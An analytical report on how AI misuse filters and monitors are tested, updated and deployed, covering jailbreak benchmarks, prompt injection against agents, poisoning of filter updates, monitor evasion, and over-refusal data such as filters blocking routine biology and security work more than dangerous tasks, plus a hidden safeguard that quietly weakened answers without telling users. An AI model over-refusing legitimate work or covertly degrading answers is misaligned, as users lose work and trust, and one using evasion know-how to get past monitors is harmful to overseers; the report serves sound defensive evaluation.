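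Sharma and colleagues also generate training data, but from a written description of forbidden and permitted content. A company can also update this kind of filter before anyone has seen an attack, by rewriting the description.

### What the benchmark can show

Peng and colleagues prepared the variants in advance, and nobody revised them after seeing the updated filter. The 15-fold reduction therefore measures how well an update carries over to a modified attack, not how long it lasts against someone who keeps trying. The researchers warn that attackers who know the update method might design attacks around it.

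The 240-fold figure is also imprecise. With 100 test requests per strategy, the three models faced at most about 1,800 attacks using the known strategies. Even if all of them had succeeded at first, a 240-fold reduction would leave only seven or eight successful attacks, and a few more or fewer would change the factor substantially.

A larger gap is that the benchmark assumes the company can recognize a harmful answer after the user has received it, so every attack the filter learns from is a real one. On the invented service from the earlier sections, the company would have to find 10 misses among nearly a million exchanges. The benchmark leaves out the delay between an attack's first use and its discovery, which may well be the longest part of a real response. Peng and colleagues suggest rewarding outsiders who report jailbreaks. They also say that rapid response suits misuse in which each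 failure does little harm, since a repair comes too late if a single answer can cause serious harm.

A single language model, a version of Llama 3, judged whether each answer was harmful. If it missed the same share of harmful answers before and after the update, the measured reduction would still be accurate. But Eiras and colleagues found that such judges can be sensitive to style. If this one missed more harmful answers because of the variants' unusual formats, the filter would look better on those variants than it was.

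The refusal figures are the study's weakest evidence about live services. Two automated tools had already screened the WildChat queries for inappropriate content, which removed many of the requests that a filter is most likely to block by mistake. The updates also trained on WildChat queries, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some of the good result probably comes from a better fit to that collection. Part of the result also follows directly from resetting the threshold to the old refusal rate. The small rise in refusals is therefore good news for people with ordinary questions, but it is little evidence of how often the filters would block virologists' legitimate questions.

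Unscreened queries can also contain jailbreaks that get mislabeled as harmless. *JailbreaksOverTime*, described below, reports finding 54 jailbreaks among about 19,700 WildChat prompts. If these had stayed labeled as harmless, a perfect detector would have appeared to have a false positive rate of 0.27%, nearly three times the 0.1% target.

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless uses this approach in its ASL-3 safeguards, its stricter protections for more capable models. The paper also shows that attackers can corrupt the updates through the attacks the filter learns from.

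### Retraining every week

Peng and colleagues tested a single update. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested updates to a detector over ten months, using about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data and never updated missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later.

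The researchers then retrained the detector every week on its own labels, with no new human labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% without retraining. Retraining on correct labels for every prompt did no better. This is surprising because a malware detector had quickly degraded when it labeled its own training data.

Piet and colleagues attribute the method's success to the slow pace at which jailbreaks changed. Most of each week's jailbreaks resembled earlier ones closely enough for the detector to label them correctly. However, the method is fragile. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught at a 0.3% false positive rate, by the amount of human-labeled data the detector started with.

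| Weekly retraining | One month of initial labels | One week of initial labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 95.5% |
| On correct labels | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| On the detector's own labels | 99.8% | 97.3% |

A detector that started with one week of labels and retrained monthly on its own verdicts caught 95.6%, about the same as it would have without retraining. When it retrained on only the most uncertain half of the data, it did slightly worse than a detector that was never retrained. Analysts labeled the uncertain cases in the malware studies, but here the detector labeled them itself, and those are the cases it is most likely to get wrong.

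The way the researchers built the dataset probably made self-labeling easier. They drew about 3,000 of the jailbreaks from only 76 templates on a public website, in proportion to users' votes, and combined them with different harmful requests. Each template therefore appears about 39 times on average, and a typical week contains mostly repeated templates. The researchers also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector or try to avoid it. Their experiment measures how public jailbreaks drifted in 2023 and provides little evidence about evasion.

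Self-labeling failed on unfamiliar attacks. When Piet and colleagues tested the retrained detector on two automated attack methods absent from its training data, it caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that drew harmful answers. Their second method, meant for such cases, takes a suspicious prompt, replaces the harmful request inside it with ten others, and checks whether a model answers those too. It caught 51% and 79% of the same prompts because it tests an attack's effect rather than its wording. Its false positive rate was 1%, so the researchers recommend using it to alert analysts to new attacks, not to retrain the detector automatically. It could provide some of the detection that Peng and colleagues assumed.

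*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that periodically searches for newly published jailbreak datasets and papers and adds them to its stored knowledge. This could provide examples of attacks sooner when researchers publish them, but not when attackers keep them private.

### Forgetting earlier attacks

A neural network trained on new examples can get worse at what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A filter updated to block a new jailbreak could start missing older ones. Peng and colleagues trained on all their attack strategies at once, so their benchmark can't measure this effect.

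The standard remedy for forgetting is replay, mixing stored examples of earlier attacks into each update. Some of the evidence comes from detectors of computer-generated images, which must keep up with new generators. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) reports that replay greatly reduced forgetting of older generators, while training on the newest data alone wasn't enough. If the store has a fixed size, though, each new generator leaves less room for the earlier ones. For jailbreaks, *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (2025) tested a defense that keeps learning during an attack. Removing replay raised attack success on Llama 3 by only about one percentage point, so replay's benefit may depend on how much the attacks differ and how long the updates continue.

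In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) test a filter that identifies prompts that look unlike its training data, treats them as new jailbreaks and retrains on them one at a time. The filter needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance on each of ten attack types. They also updated one filter on all ten types in turn, and it blocked every test attack. But they tested each type right after the filter had learned it, so this result doesn't support their claim that it remembered the earlier types. To measure forgetting, they would have had to repeat the first nine tests after the tenth update.

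They did check whether the updates harmed performance on ordinary prompts, both safe and unsafe, and found almost no change. A company needs to test old jailbreaks as well as ordinary prompts, because a filter can keep recognizing plainly worded harmful requests while getting worse at catching an old jailbreak, which usually looks quite different.

### Refusals after an update

The experiments measure over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests, less carefully than they measure attack success.

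*AdaptiveGuard* updated its filter only on jailbreaks, without any harmless prompts, so nothing in the updates discouraged the filter from flagging everything. Yang and colleagues then tested it on 640 unsafe and 314 safe prompts and report a median F1 score of 0.85. If unsafe prompts are the positive class, as is usual, a filter that flagged all 954 prompts would have 67% precision, 100% recall and an F1 score of 0.80. Two of the alternatives they tested, including full retraining of their own filter, had median scores of 0.80. An F1 score on a test set made up mostly of unsafe prompts can therefore hide severe over-refusal. The false positive rate on the safe prompts would have shown how often each filter flagged harmless requests.

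Small test sets are another weakness. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports that repeated safety updates made a model refuse at most one more of 56 harmless prompts. This is evidence against a large increase in refusals, but one in 56 is 1.8%, and a live service may have a limit of 0.1% on refusals of harmless prompts, which is too low to check with 56 prompts.

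The same update can also affect harmless tasks differently depending on which model the filter uses. In *FORK*, Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) developed written instructions for filtering the actions of AI agents, which are models that use tools such as email or payment software. With no attacker present, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 87.6% of the harmless tasks in AgentDojo, a public test set, both without a filter and when a second copy of Sonnet 4.5 applied the instructions. When a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, applied them, the completion rate fell to 75.3%. A company that replaces the model behind its filter should therefore repeat its tests on harmless traffic even if the rules stay the same.

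### Repeated rounds between attacker and defender

More recent experiments let the attacker respond to each update. Several of them study prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that another person's AI agent will read. The user is the victim of prompt injection, whereas a misuse filter has to stop the user, but in both cases the defender has to update against an attacker who reacts.

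*CoDeL* (2026) compares fixed and adapting attackers. Against a fixed set of attacks, a defender that learned reduced attack success from 40% to under 5% within three rounds. Against an attacker that also learned, success fell from 29% to 3%, but this took ten rounds and the decline was less steady. When only the attacker learned, success rose from 27% to 66%. So a defense can do well on a test with fixed variants, like the one in RapidResponseBench, and still be vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

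The results in *FORK* support the same conclusion. On AgentDojo's original, fixed attacks, Sonnet 4.5 with no filter carried out the attacker's goal in 0.1% of cases. Man and colleagues then built a new test, mostly from AgentDojo's scenarios, in which the attacker could read what had happened and adjust. The attacker succeeded in 66.3% of cases. Adaptation doesn't explain the whole difference, because the new attacker also had five attempts and could alter the user's messages to the agent.

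Man and colleagues trained their filter by alternating updates to an attacker and a defender for four rounds. They kept every earlier version of the attacker and trained each new defender against a mixture of them, so that fixing the filter against the latest attack wouldn't reopen an old weakness.

The finished filter reduced attack success from 78.4% to 14.1%, averaged over three agents, against an adaptive attacker based on a different model from the one used in training. The filter was less effective when the user was the attacker, which is the case closest to chatbot misuse. For the Sonnet 4.5 agent, it reduced attack success from 54.9% to between 19.5% and 24.5%, depending on which model ran the filter.

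Other experiments had weaker results. In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had one AI system invent jailbreaks while another added rules to a filter after each jailbreak that worked. The final filter blocked 45% of attacks with almost no false positives.

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found that updating the defender brought no benefit on the most important measure, the attack success rate. The defender was the model itself, with no separate filter. In each round, an attacker model trained twice, and the defender then trained to prefer a short refusal to each harmful answer it had given. By the later rounds, the defender chose the refusal in every training pair. Yet attacks in the last two rounds still succeeded 57% to 65% of the time, about the same as the 51% to 67% against a defender that was never updated. Each update was brief, so longer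 training might have worked better. A company that judged its updates by how well the defender had learned the observed attacks would have thought it was making progress.

*FORK* also provides rare evidence on how much a refusal message helps an attacker. Man and colleagues compared a filter that gave no specific reason for blocking an action with one that gave explanations based on handwritten rules. The explanations raised attack success from 30.3% to 39.3%. When the filter instead used instructions developed against an attacker who read every message, success was 31.1%, and the agent completed 9.8 percentage points more of the harmless tasks under attack than with the uninformative refusals. Those messages relied on a record of the user's actual request, which the attacker couldn't change. A misuse filter has no such record, because the user reading the explanation may be the attacker.

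## Trial and monitoring data from live AI services

The experiments on updating filters used attacks and harmless prompts that researchers had collected in advance. A live service receives whatever people send, including harmless requests that nobody would think to put in a test set. Usually only the company can study that traffic, so outsiders depend on the few figures it publishes. Some of the most detailed figures concern Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained on examples generated from a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content. Cunningham and colleagues' *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four versions, all meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

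### A cheap screen and a closer look

An exchange classifier, which reads the request and the answer together, is harder to fool than separate input and output classifiers. It also takes a lot of compute, because a second language model has to read everything the first one reads and writes. Cunningham and colleagues' first exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the pair of classifiers it replaced. Their final system uses less by dividing the work into two stages.

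The first stage is a linear probe. For every token, Claude computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. The service would normally discard these after use. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

*z* = *w* · *ψ* + *b*

Here *ψ* is the list of activations from all layers, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant and *z* is the score. A higher *z* means a higher estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses activations that Claude has already computed. For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the researchers calculate that a probe on a large model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

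Training the probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score partway through. Two conversations can open with the same chemistry question and only one turn harmful. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to score that shared opening at 50%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight to the tokens the probe scored highest, so it is penalized little for giving a harmless opening a low score, even if the exchange later turns harmful. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger a flag.

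When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to the second stage, a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe's output still contributes to the decision at this stage because the probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier attack tests, combining them let fewer attacks through than using either alone. The researchers chose the best weights using the same exchanges on which they reported the results, which biases the results in the combination's favor, but equal weights did nearly as well.

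The system can tolerate many false positives from the probe, since it doesn't refuse an exchange just because the probe escalates it. Misses are more serious because an attack that the probe gives a low score never reaches the second classifier, so the whole system's recall can't be higher than the probe's.

### What a flag rate of 0.05% means

Anthropic ran the final system in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% overall, so the second stage cleared about 99% of the exchanges it received.

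Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". That claim requires labeling the flagged exchanges as harmful or harmless. Cunningham and colleagues report no such labels, and without them the figure is only the rate at which exchanges were flagged, whether harmful or not.

A flag rate of 0.05% limits the harm to ordinary users, because the filter can't have wrongly flagged more than 500 exchanges in a million. But precision and recall can't be calculated from the flag rate alone. Suppose 100 exchanges in a million are misuse, as on the invented service from earlier sections. If a filter flags 500 exchanges and catches 90 of those 100, its precision is 18%. If it catches only 10, its precision is 2%. Precision can't exceed 20% at that base rate, because at least 400 of the 500 flags must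 be on harmless exchanges.

Labeling the flags would help, but some would be hard to label. Salon's *Anthropic says it blocked use of bad actors developing bioweapons* (2026) describes a request for help with a grant application, which Anthropic's biology classifier blocked in May. The application was for research on the chikungunya virus at a military institute. Anthropic said similar research could lead to better vaccines or make the virus more dangerous. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether the block was a false positive.

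An average flag rate over all traffic also doesn't show which users are flagged most. If, hypothetically, 1% of exchanges concerned biology or chemistry and all the flags fell on those, their flag rate would be 5%, a hundred times the published figure. Uneven flagging is a realistic concern because Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than separate classifiers did. They don't break down the final system's flags by subject.

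In computer security, refusals can be heavily concentrated in particular kinds of work. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) analyzed 2,390 real exchanges from a competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, so every refusal was a false positive. Refusals made up 12.2% of the exchanges overall, 43.8% of those about securing a system and none of those about reading logs. Requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused. The refusals came from the model itself, not a separate filter, but a filter that relies on the same words would affect the same people.

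A flag rate also leaves out traffic that never reaches the filter. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. This gap would not have changed the flag rate on the rest of the traffic.

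### The fall from 0.38%

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% of its original system, which Sharma and colleagues tested in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues also built their own version of that older design and measured it on live traffic, and their results make the improvement look much smaller.

| System | Flag rate on live traffic | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) |
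|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system's flag rate is 32% lower than 0.073%, but higher than the rates of both intermediate designs. It is 39% higher than the rate of the two-stage cascade, an earlier version that used a small language model instead of the probe.

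So most of the fall from 0.38% came before any of the new designs, probably because the threshold changed. Cunningham and colleagues set the older design to refuse only 0.1% of WildChat traffic, a much tighter limit than Sharma and colleagues had used. A tighter limit means fewer flags but more missed attacks. The two figures also may not measure the same thing, since Anthropic describes the 0.38% as an increase in refusals, which suggests a comparison with the same model without filters.

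The four rates in the table aren't strictly comparable either. The paper describes them as refusal rates from the first week after deployment, but the final system's 0.050% matches the result of the month-long shadow trial. If the earlier filters were blocking when Anthropic measured them, users who reworded a blocked question could have added flags that shadow mode wouldn't produce. The systems also guarded different Claude models, whose users may ask for different things. The gap between 0.036% and 0.050% could easily come from such differences in traffic.

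The final system's clearest advantage is that it needs less computing power, about an eighth as much as the two-stage cascade and about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier. Anthropic puts this at roughly 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, so a company has little reason to leave any of its traffic unscreened.

### Twenty-one bypasses in 1.7 million queries

To measure how well each system resists attack, Anthropic paid outside testers to get answers to eight questions about weapons. The top reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. Cunningham and colleagues count a "high-risk vulnerability" (here called a serious bypass) when a single attack gets answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Language models graded the answers.

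The counts are small, so chance could have changed them a good deal. If an average of λ bypasses would turn up in a given amount of testing, and each occurs independently, the probability of finding exactly *k* follows the Poisson distribution:

*P*(*k*) = λ^*k* e^(−λ) / *k*!

A 95% interval contains the values of λ that are reasonably compatible with the count. For a single bypass, the interval runs from 0.025 to 5.6. The table gives the counts and their intervals as rates per million queries.

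| System | Serious bypasses | Queries | Bypasses per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The counts barely support Cunningham and colleagues' claim that the final system is the most robust of the four. It had one bypass in 198,000 queries, while the two intermediate designs together had seven in 795,000. If the final system's true bypass rate were the same as their combined rate, testers would still have found at most one bypass about 48% of the time. A second bypass would have raised its measured rate to 10.1 per million queries, higher than that of either intermediate design.

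The evidence that the final system improves on the previous generation is somewhat better. If the two were equally strong, a result at least this favorable to the final system would occur about 15% of the time. The three newer designs, which all use exchange classifiers, had a combined eight bypasses in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. If the newer designs were no stronger than the older one, a gap at least this large in their favor would occur about 4.5% of the time. So exchange classifiers probably resist attack better than separate input and output classifiers, but the data can't show which of the three designs is best.

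Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because testers' queries aren't independent. One person may send thousands of variations on a single idea, and a skilled tester may find several bypasses. Before testing the last two systems, Anthropic raised the maximum reward, replaced four of the eight questions and showed testers the old questions with their grading criteria. Better-prepared testers would make the later systems look weaker than they are. Anthropic also reduced the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, which could have changed what people attempted.

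The query totals also depend partly on the classifier, because they include only testers who had more than 5% of their queries refused. This threshold is meant to exclude people who used the free access for other purposes. A stricter classifier puts more testers above the threshold, which adds queries and lowers the bypass rate.

The paper also reports the time to the first bypass, which was longest for the final system, at 30 hours, among the four systems. However, the quickest of 13 bypasses will usually be quicker than a single bypass, even if the filters are equally strong. A count of zero can also mislead. Testers in the reward program found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. For the final system, Cunningham and colleagues report only the results of the reward program, where testers again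 found no universal jailbreak.

### A monitor that flags without blocking

Constitutional Classifiers cover a narrow set of dangers and have to decide during the conversation. For broader misuse, Anthropic also runs a monitor called self-assessment, which Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*. After each answer, the service adds a short instruction for Claude to judge the safety of the conversation. Claude states whether the user may have asked for something harmful, the kind of harm, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation, with a one-sentence explanation. Because Claude has already processed the conversation, each assessment requires little extra computing.

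According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the monitor has run since June 2026 and covers a large share of Claude's traffic. Users don't see its assessments, and it doesn't block anything by itself. An attacker therefore gets no immediate signal that a request was flagged, although Anthropic may keep the conversation for investigation.

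On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. If the stronger classifier hypothetically flagged 1,000 conversations in a million, self-assessment would flag 780 of those and about 9,990 others. That false positive rate would be far too high for a blocking filter, but it may be acceptable for a monitor, because reviewers can start with the conversations with the highest priority scores.

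The stronger classifier is also a language model working from written instructions, so the 78% measures how often two models agree. The self-assessment monitor's recall on real misuse could be well above or below that. Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful, and the stronger classifier flags 700 of them along with 300 harmless ones. The monitor flags 780 of the conversations that the stronger classifier flagged. In the worst case, those 780 include all 300 harmless conversations and only 480 harmful ones, and the monitor misses every harmful conversation that the stronger classifier missed, so its recall is 48%. In the best case, the 780 include all 700 harmful conversations, and the monitor also catches the 300 that the stronger classifier missed, so its recall is 100%.

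The false positive rate has the same weakness. If self-assessment finds misuse that the stronger classifier missed, the comparison counts it as a false positive. This probably happens, since Zhang and colleagues report that the monitor has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't found. The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড* reports, for example, that in August alone the monitor found more than 100,000 incidents related to child sexual abuse, all linked to one customer.

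The opposite problem is that a disguised request can fool both models, in which case it lowers neither figure. Claude assesses the conversation with the attacker's text still in it, so whatever persuaded Claude to answer might also persuade it that the answer was safe. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the monitor can miss harmful activity, especially when someone deliberately tries to evade it.

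Prothom Alo also describes a test in which researchers removed examples of fraud and cyberattacks from the monitor's training data, and it still caught 90% of such cases. This suggests the monitor can detect categories of misuse it wasn't trained on. But Claude would have learned a great deal about fraud and hacking from other data, so the test can't show how the monitor would handle a new kind of misuse or a disguised request.

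To estimate recall from the 78%, Anthropic would need experts to label a sample from each of four groups of conversations: those that both models flagged, those that only one model flagged, those that only the other flagged, and the vast majority that neither flagged.

### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic's classifier for questions about nuclear weapons shows how a test with known labels can differ from live use. Anthropic developed it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. The NNSA couldn't share classified information and Anthropic couldn't share users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts. The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs and checked that the classifier's scores matched the expected labels.

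The filter caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and was right on 96.2% of prompts overall. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, because with no false positives, every error was a missed harmful prompt. Even in a set of 900 prompts, only about 240 would have been harmless, and zero mistakes in 240 is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 1.2%. This test therefore can't fully support Anthropic's suggestion that the filter would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

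Anthropic deployed the classifier on a percentage of Claude conversations. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it wrongly flagged some people who were only discussing those events. The test had not covered this change in what ordinary people talk about, which is a case of drift with no attacker involved. Anthropic caught the mistakes with a second tool that summarizes several flagged conversations together, which gave enough context to show that people were discussing current events.

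The live trial also tested detection by accident. Anthropic employees who didn't know about the classifier were testing Claude with deliberately worrying prompts, and the classifier flagged them. These labels are more reliable than most because the employees' purpose was known. They show that the classifier worked on the live system, but Anthropic doesn't report how many prompts the employees sent, how many the classifier missed, or its precision and recall on live traffic.

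### Outside tests of biology refusals

People outside the companies can't label live traffic, but they can send their own requests to a live service and count the refusals. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) did this with 107 biology tasks for AI agents. Of these, 61 were routine tasks adapted from published research, such as designing molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenom. The other 46 were fictional and contained a hidden danger that an agent could find only by analyzing the attached data.

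They tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, some with two different sets of tools, for a total of 16 combinations. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the dangerous ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the dangerous ones. In most refusals, the company's filter blocked the task before the model could reason about it. For example, the filter on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused only another 4%.

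Combinations that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more dangerous ones (correlation 0.91). The researchers conclude that the filters react to words such as "pathogen" rather than to the underlying biology. On this evidence, the companies differ mainly in how strict their filters are, and much less in how well the filters separate dangerous from legitimate work.

Youden's J is a standard way to measure that separation. It is the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless requests refused, so a filter that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on biology prompts drawn from public databases, uses it because ranking models by refusal rates alone can be misleading. Nearly every combination would have a negative score on Wintermute and colleagues' tasks.

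The researchers designed the tasks to have misleading wording, filling the routine ones with alarming terms and keeping those terms out of the dangerous ones. The results therefore don't show that the filters do worse than chance in real use. An ordinary request for help with a weapon would often contain the alarming terms, and the filters might well catch it. Wintermute and colleagues also say an ideal agent might refuse some of the routine tasks, so a refusal isn't always a false positive. Half of the 16 researchers work for LatchBio or American Wetware, companies that may benefit commercially from looser filters.

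A test with plainer requests gave very different results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes scores for 13 models on BioTIER, a set of biology questions from the biosecurity organization SecureBio. The models responded as expected to between 97.2% and 100% of 144 harmless prompts, some of which were safe questions about sensitive topics. They did worse on the 398 high-risk requests, where the Beam model had the second-highest refusal rate, at 64.6%. Blocks by the companies' own filters counted as refusals.

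Both sets of results can be accurate. A biologist who asks a textbook question will rarely be refused, but one who gives an agent a long task involving toxins or viruses may be refused often, since a block at any step can end the task. A company that tests its filter only on plain questions won't notice the refusals on long tasks. Neither benchmark can show how often real users are wrongly refused, because nobody outside the companies knows how common each kind of request is.

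Wintermute and colleagues also asked the agents to judge whether a task should go ahead, without performing it. GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the dangerous tasks when asked only to judge them, compared with 13% when asked to carry them out. The researchers treat this as only preliminary evidence that reasoning about the data helps, since filters had blocked so many attempts that few were left to compare.

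### When customers review the flags

Some business customers don't let Anthropic keep their conversations, so its staff can't label them. On November 23, 2026, the company opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the system as a way to detect misuse without keeping customer data. The system stores encrypted records in the customer's own cloud account, and automated software searches them for patterns across many requests. It looks for users who split an attack into separate steps and for agents that do more than their user intended.

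When the software flags transcripts, it creates a report called a Safety Case. According to Abdullahi in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, the report lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of the flagged transcripts. The customer's security team reviews those transcripts and tells Anthropic what it found. Anthropic receives information about the monitoring but can't read the prompts or answers. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the customer's staff also can't directly read the stored safety records, so reviewers may need the customer's own logs to see what happened.

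Customers have information that Anthropic lacks. For example, a customer's security team knows whether an employee had permission to test the company's network. The team can therefore quickly recognize a benign trigger, a case where the monitor correctly detects hacking but the hacking is authorized. The team's verdicts could be more accurate than those of an Anthropic reviewer who sees only the text.

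But Anthropic can't check those verdicts. Security analysts with too many alerts tend to close cases without reading them carefully, and a customer may not want to report that its own employee was responsible. If a customer set up its account to misuse Claude, the attacker would be reviewing its own flagged exchanges. Anthropic can calculate precision from customers' reports, but to correct it for reviewers' mistakes, it would need trusted labels on the same kind of flagged exchange.

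Recall is even harder to measure, because customers review only what the monitor flags. Anthropic also can't use the missed exchanges to improve the monitor, because it has promised not to train models or classifiers on this data, according to Exame. Exame also reports that the monitor doesn't automatically cover everything a customer does with Claude, and can leave out uploaded files, the results of batch jobs and sessions with Anthropic's managed agents.

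Customers could supply some of the missing evidence by running authorized drills, in which their own staff imitate attacks without warning the reviewers. Each customer would know how many simulated attacks it ran and could tell Anthropic how many the monitor flagged and how many the reviewers confirmed, without sharing any transcripts.

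## Filters changed after release: Claude Fable 5 and other cases

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and within two months announced changes to three of the model's safeguards. It made a hidden safeguard visible after users protested, retrained the cybersecurity filter after a reported bypass, and narrowed the biology filter because it blocked too many harmless questions. Anthropic publicly explained each change, but nearly all the figures come from the company itself.

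### The filters at launch

Claude Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to vetted organizations. Extra filters allowed Anthropic to release Fable 5 to everyone else. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described filters for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. The service sent flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user about the switch. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, software developers instead got a refusal with a stated category, unless they had set up a fallback themselves.

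The cyber filter has the same two-stage design as the latest Constitutional Classifiers, a probe followed by a separate language model. To train the filter, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges about hacking and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it feared most. It then added attacks from automated red-teamers, programs that try to break the filter. It gave extra weight in the training data to long tasks by AI agents, because widespread abuse would depend on them.

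Anthropic made Claude Fable 5's filters stricter than it wanted so that it could release the model sooner. It sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" was sent to the weaker model the day after launch, but got a normal answer by the time the article appeared. One question is weak evidence, but Anthropic was probably adjusting the filter between its public announcements.

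Fable 5 had mostly withstood attack tests before its launch. Outside testers in a reward program found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. One of Anthropic's partners sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, some using 30 published jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. But the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

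### What the launch figures count

Anthropic published several rates at launch, each a share of something different.

| Figure | What it measures | Filters covered |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Sessions with at least one fallback | Cyber, biology and chemistry, and distillation together |
| About 0.03% | Traffic affected (an estimate) | The hidden safeguard on AI development |
| Under 0.1% | Organizations that produced most of that traffic | The hidden safeguard on AI development |
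| 407 of 410 | Test episodes flagged | Cyber |

A session can contain many requests, so dividing 5% by 0.03% doesn't show that the visible filters fired about 170 times as often as the hidden safeguard. If every session had 20 requests, a session rate of 5% could mean that the filters flagged anywhere from 0.25% of requests (one in each affected session) to 5% (all 20 in each affected session).

Anthropic didn't break down the 5% by filter, but most biology requests triggered a fallback, so a biologist would have seen one in nearly every working session. Someone drafting contracts might never have seen one. Neither the 5% nor the 0.03% is an error rate.

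The closest figure to a published recall comes from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Anthropic made five attempts at each flaw under each of two setups, and the filter flagged 407 of the 410 attempts (99.3%). With only three misses, the true miss rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 0.15% to 2.1%.

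These were undisguised hacking tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how the filter handles jailbreaks. An attempt could last 300 turns, each a round in which the model acts and sees what happened. The filter took an average of 27 turns to flag an attempt. A filter with dozens of chances to detect an attack will do better than one that must judge a single request. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 made no progress on its cyber tests when the filter was blocking, so the early turns were probably mostly harmless preparation.

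### The safeguard that users couldn't see

The launch announcement didn't mention the safeguard on AI development, which Anthropic disclosed only on page 13 of the 319-page system card. The safeguard applied to requests from people building the most advanced language models, for example by designing specialized chips or the systems that spread training over many computers. Fable 5 still answered these requests, but less well, and users were not notified.

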